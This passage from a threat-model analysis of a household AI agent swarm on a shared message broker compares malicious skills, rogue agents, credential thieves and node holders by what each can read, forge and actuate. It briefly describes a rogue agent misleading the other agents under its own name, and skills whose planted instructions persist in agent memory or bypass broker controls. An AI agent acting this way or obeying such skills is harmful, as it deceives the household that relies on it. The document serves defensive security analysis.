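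The four have almost the same power on the message channel. In Zhan and colleagues' forgery tests, the broker accepted messages from a client that had nothing but a connection to it. The broker would be unable to distinguish whether the same messages came from a skill, an agent, a stranger or a thief. The reasoned entries in the "forge" row follow from this. The "actuate" row is less certain because the tests did not record which forged orders the receiving agents carried out.

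The attackers differ more in how they get in and what else they can reach. A skill gets past the private network and the front door because the owner installs it, and it can then use files and tools that never appear on the broker. A credential holder can use only the channel, but may be in another country. That person may reach thousands of homes if a manufacturer runs one broker for all its customers, but only one home if the household runs its own.

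A shared password also makes an attacker harder to remove. The operator has to change the password on every node to shut out one attacker, and any agent that misses the change loses contact. In a household with three nodes, this may take an afternoon. If the password is built into a phone app, every customer may have to update the app before the manufacturer can withdraw the old one.

### The same attackers with separate identities

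In the next table, every agent has its own broker account and signing key, receivers check the signatures, and an access list limits each account.

| | Skill-installed client | Rogue agent | Credential holder | Node holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | As before (M), plus a way to use the host agent's key (R) | As before (R) | Obtain one agent's password and signing key, and a route to the broker (R) | As before (R for theft, M for breaking protection) |
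| Swarms reached at once | Every swarm that installs the skill (R) | One (R) | One (R) | One, or every home on the broker if the device runs it (R) |
| Can read | The host agent's topics (R); files the host leaves open (M) | Its own topics and files (R) | One agent's topics (R) | One agent's topics, or all if the device runs the broker (R); the device's storage (M) |
| Can forge | The host agent's messages (R) | No other agent's messages (R) | One agent's messages (R) | One agent's messages (R) |
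| Can actuate | The host agent's permitted orders (R); the host's tools (M) | Its permitted orders and its own tools (R) | One agent's permitted orders (R) | One agent's permitted orders; the device's own apps (R) |
| Traces left | Files on the host; unusual signing requests (R) | Signed messages that identify it (R) | One agent's account at an unfamiliar address (R) | A missing device (R); a gap in contact (M) |
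| Ease of removal | Hard: revoke one identity, reinstall the host and review its memory (R) | Hard: revoke one identity, then repair or replace the agent (R) | Easy: revoke one identity (R) | Easy for a phone; hard for the broker's machine (R) |

Almost all the changes from the first table are based on reasoning, though DJI's repair provides a little evidence. The day after the demonstration, Azdoufal's scanner could no longer find any vacuums, including his own, so DJI had cut off his access without asking owners to change anything. A correct access list, however, would have let him keep access to his own vacuum.

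The credential holder loses the most under the access list proposed for the household. A thief with Percy's password and key could read Percy's inbox and write to Rupert's, but would have to persuade Rupert to pass on an order to turn on a lamp. Rupert's credentials would be more useful to the thief because Rupert may write to both other agents, and Jeeves's would be more useful still because Jeeves may send commands directly to devices. The operator should therefore protect those two sets of credentials most carefully. An access list gives little protection if it grants every agent the rights of the most powerful one.

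A skill loses less because it can still use its host agent's authority. On Jeeves's machine, it might also bypass the broker. Jeeves controls the lights through Home Assistant's web interface, so the machine must store a credential for it. A script that can read this credential can switch the lights itself, and the broker's access list and the agents' signatures don't apply. Only isolation on the host or limits inside Home Assistant would prevent this.

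A rogue agent can no longer sign as another agent, which makes its actions easier to trace. It can still argue for a wrong answer under its own name, and the other agents may believe it.

Separate identities restrict an attacker who holds an ordinary node, but not one who controls the broker's machine. That attacker can rewrite the access list and read any message that isn't end-to-end encrypted between agents. If the agents check signatures themselves, the attacker still can't forge an order from Jeeves, but can sign as Rupert if Rupert's key is stored in usable form on the same Mac mini. Moving the broker to a locked machine that runs no agents would separate it from Rupert's key and from the agents' skills.

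### When an outsider does more harm

Insiders are probably the greater danger in a household with locked doors, a private network and default OpenClaw settings. One careless installation is enough to get a compromised skill past the locks and the private network, and its instructions may remain in an agent's memory after the owner deletes the skill. Outsiders who hold credentials or a node can still do more harm under other conditions.

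A stolen or misused credential can reach many homes when they share a large broker. Azdoufal collected data from thousands of homes with one vacuum's token, and the Meari key exposed far more. A rogue Percy could mislead two other agents and disturb one family's lights. Malicious skills can also spread widely. AIR's test skill reached some 26,000 agents by the firm's own count, but each needed a separate installation, whereas Azdoufal's client received data from other homes without anyone there having to do anything.

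Someone who holds a node can do damage even in a household that follows all the advice on isolation, where a hostile sunset script can't reach the broker or the agents' files. A visitor who finds the Mac mini running and unlocked could copy Rupert's memory, change the access list and read everyone's messages. A burglar with no technical skill could unplug it. Every order passes through the broker on that machine, so the whole swarm would stop coordinating, and signatures couldn't prevent this.

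An attacker may also begin as an insider and return as an outsider. Most of the malicious skills found so far steal secrets, and a stolen broker password or signing key keeps working after the owner deletes the skill. In the household, the attacker would still need a route into the private network, but the skill may also have copied the credentials for that. An operator who finds a malicious skill therefore has to replace every credential it could have read, including those for Tailscale and Home Assistant.
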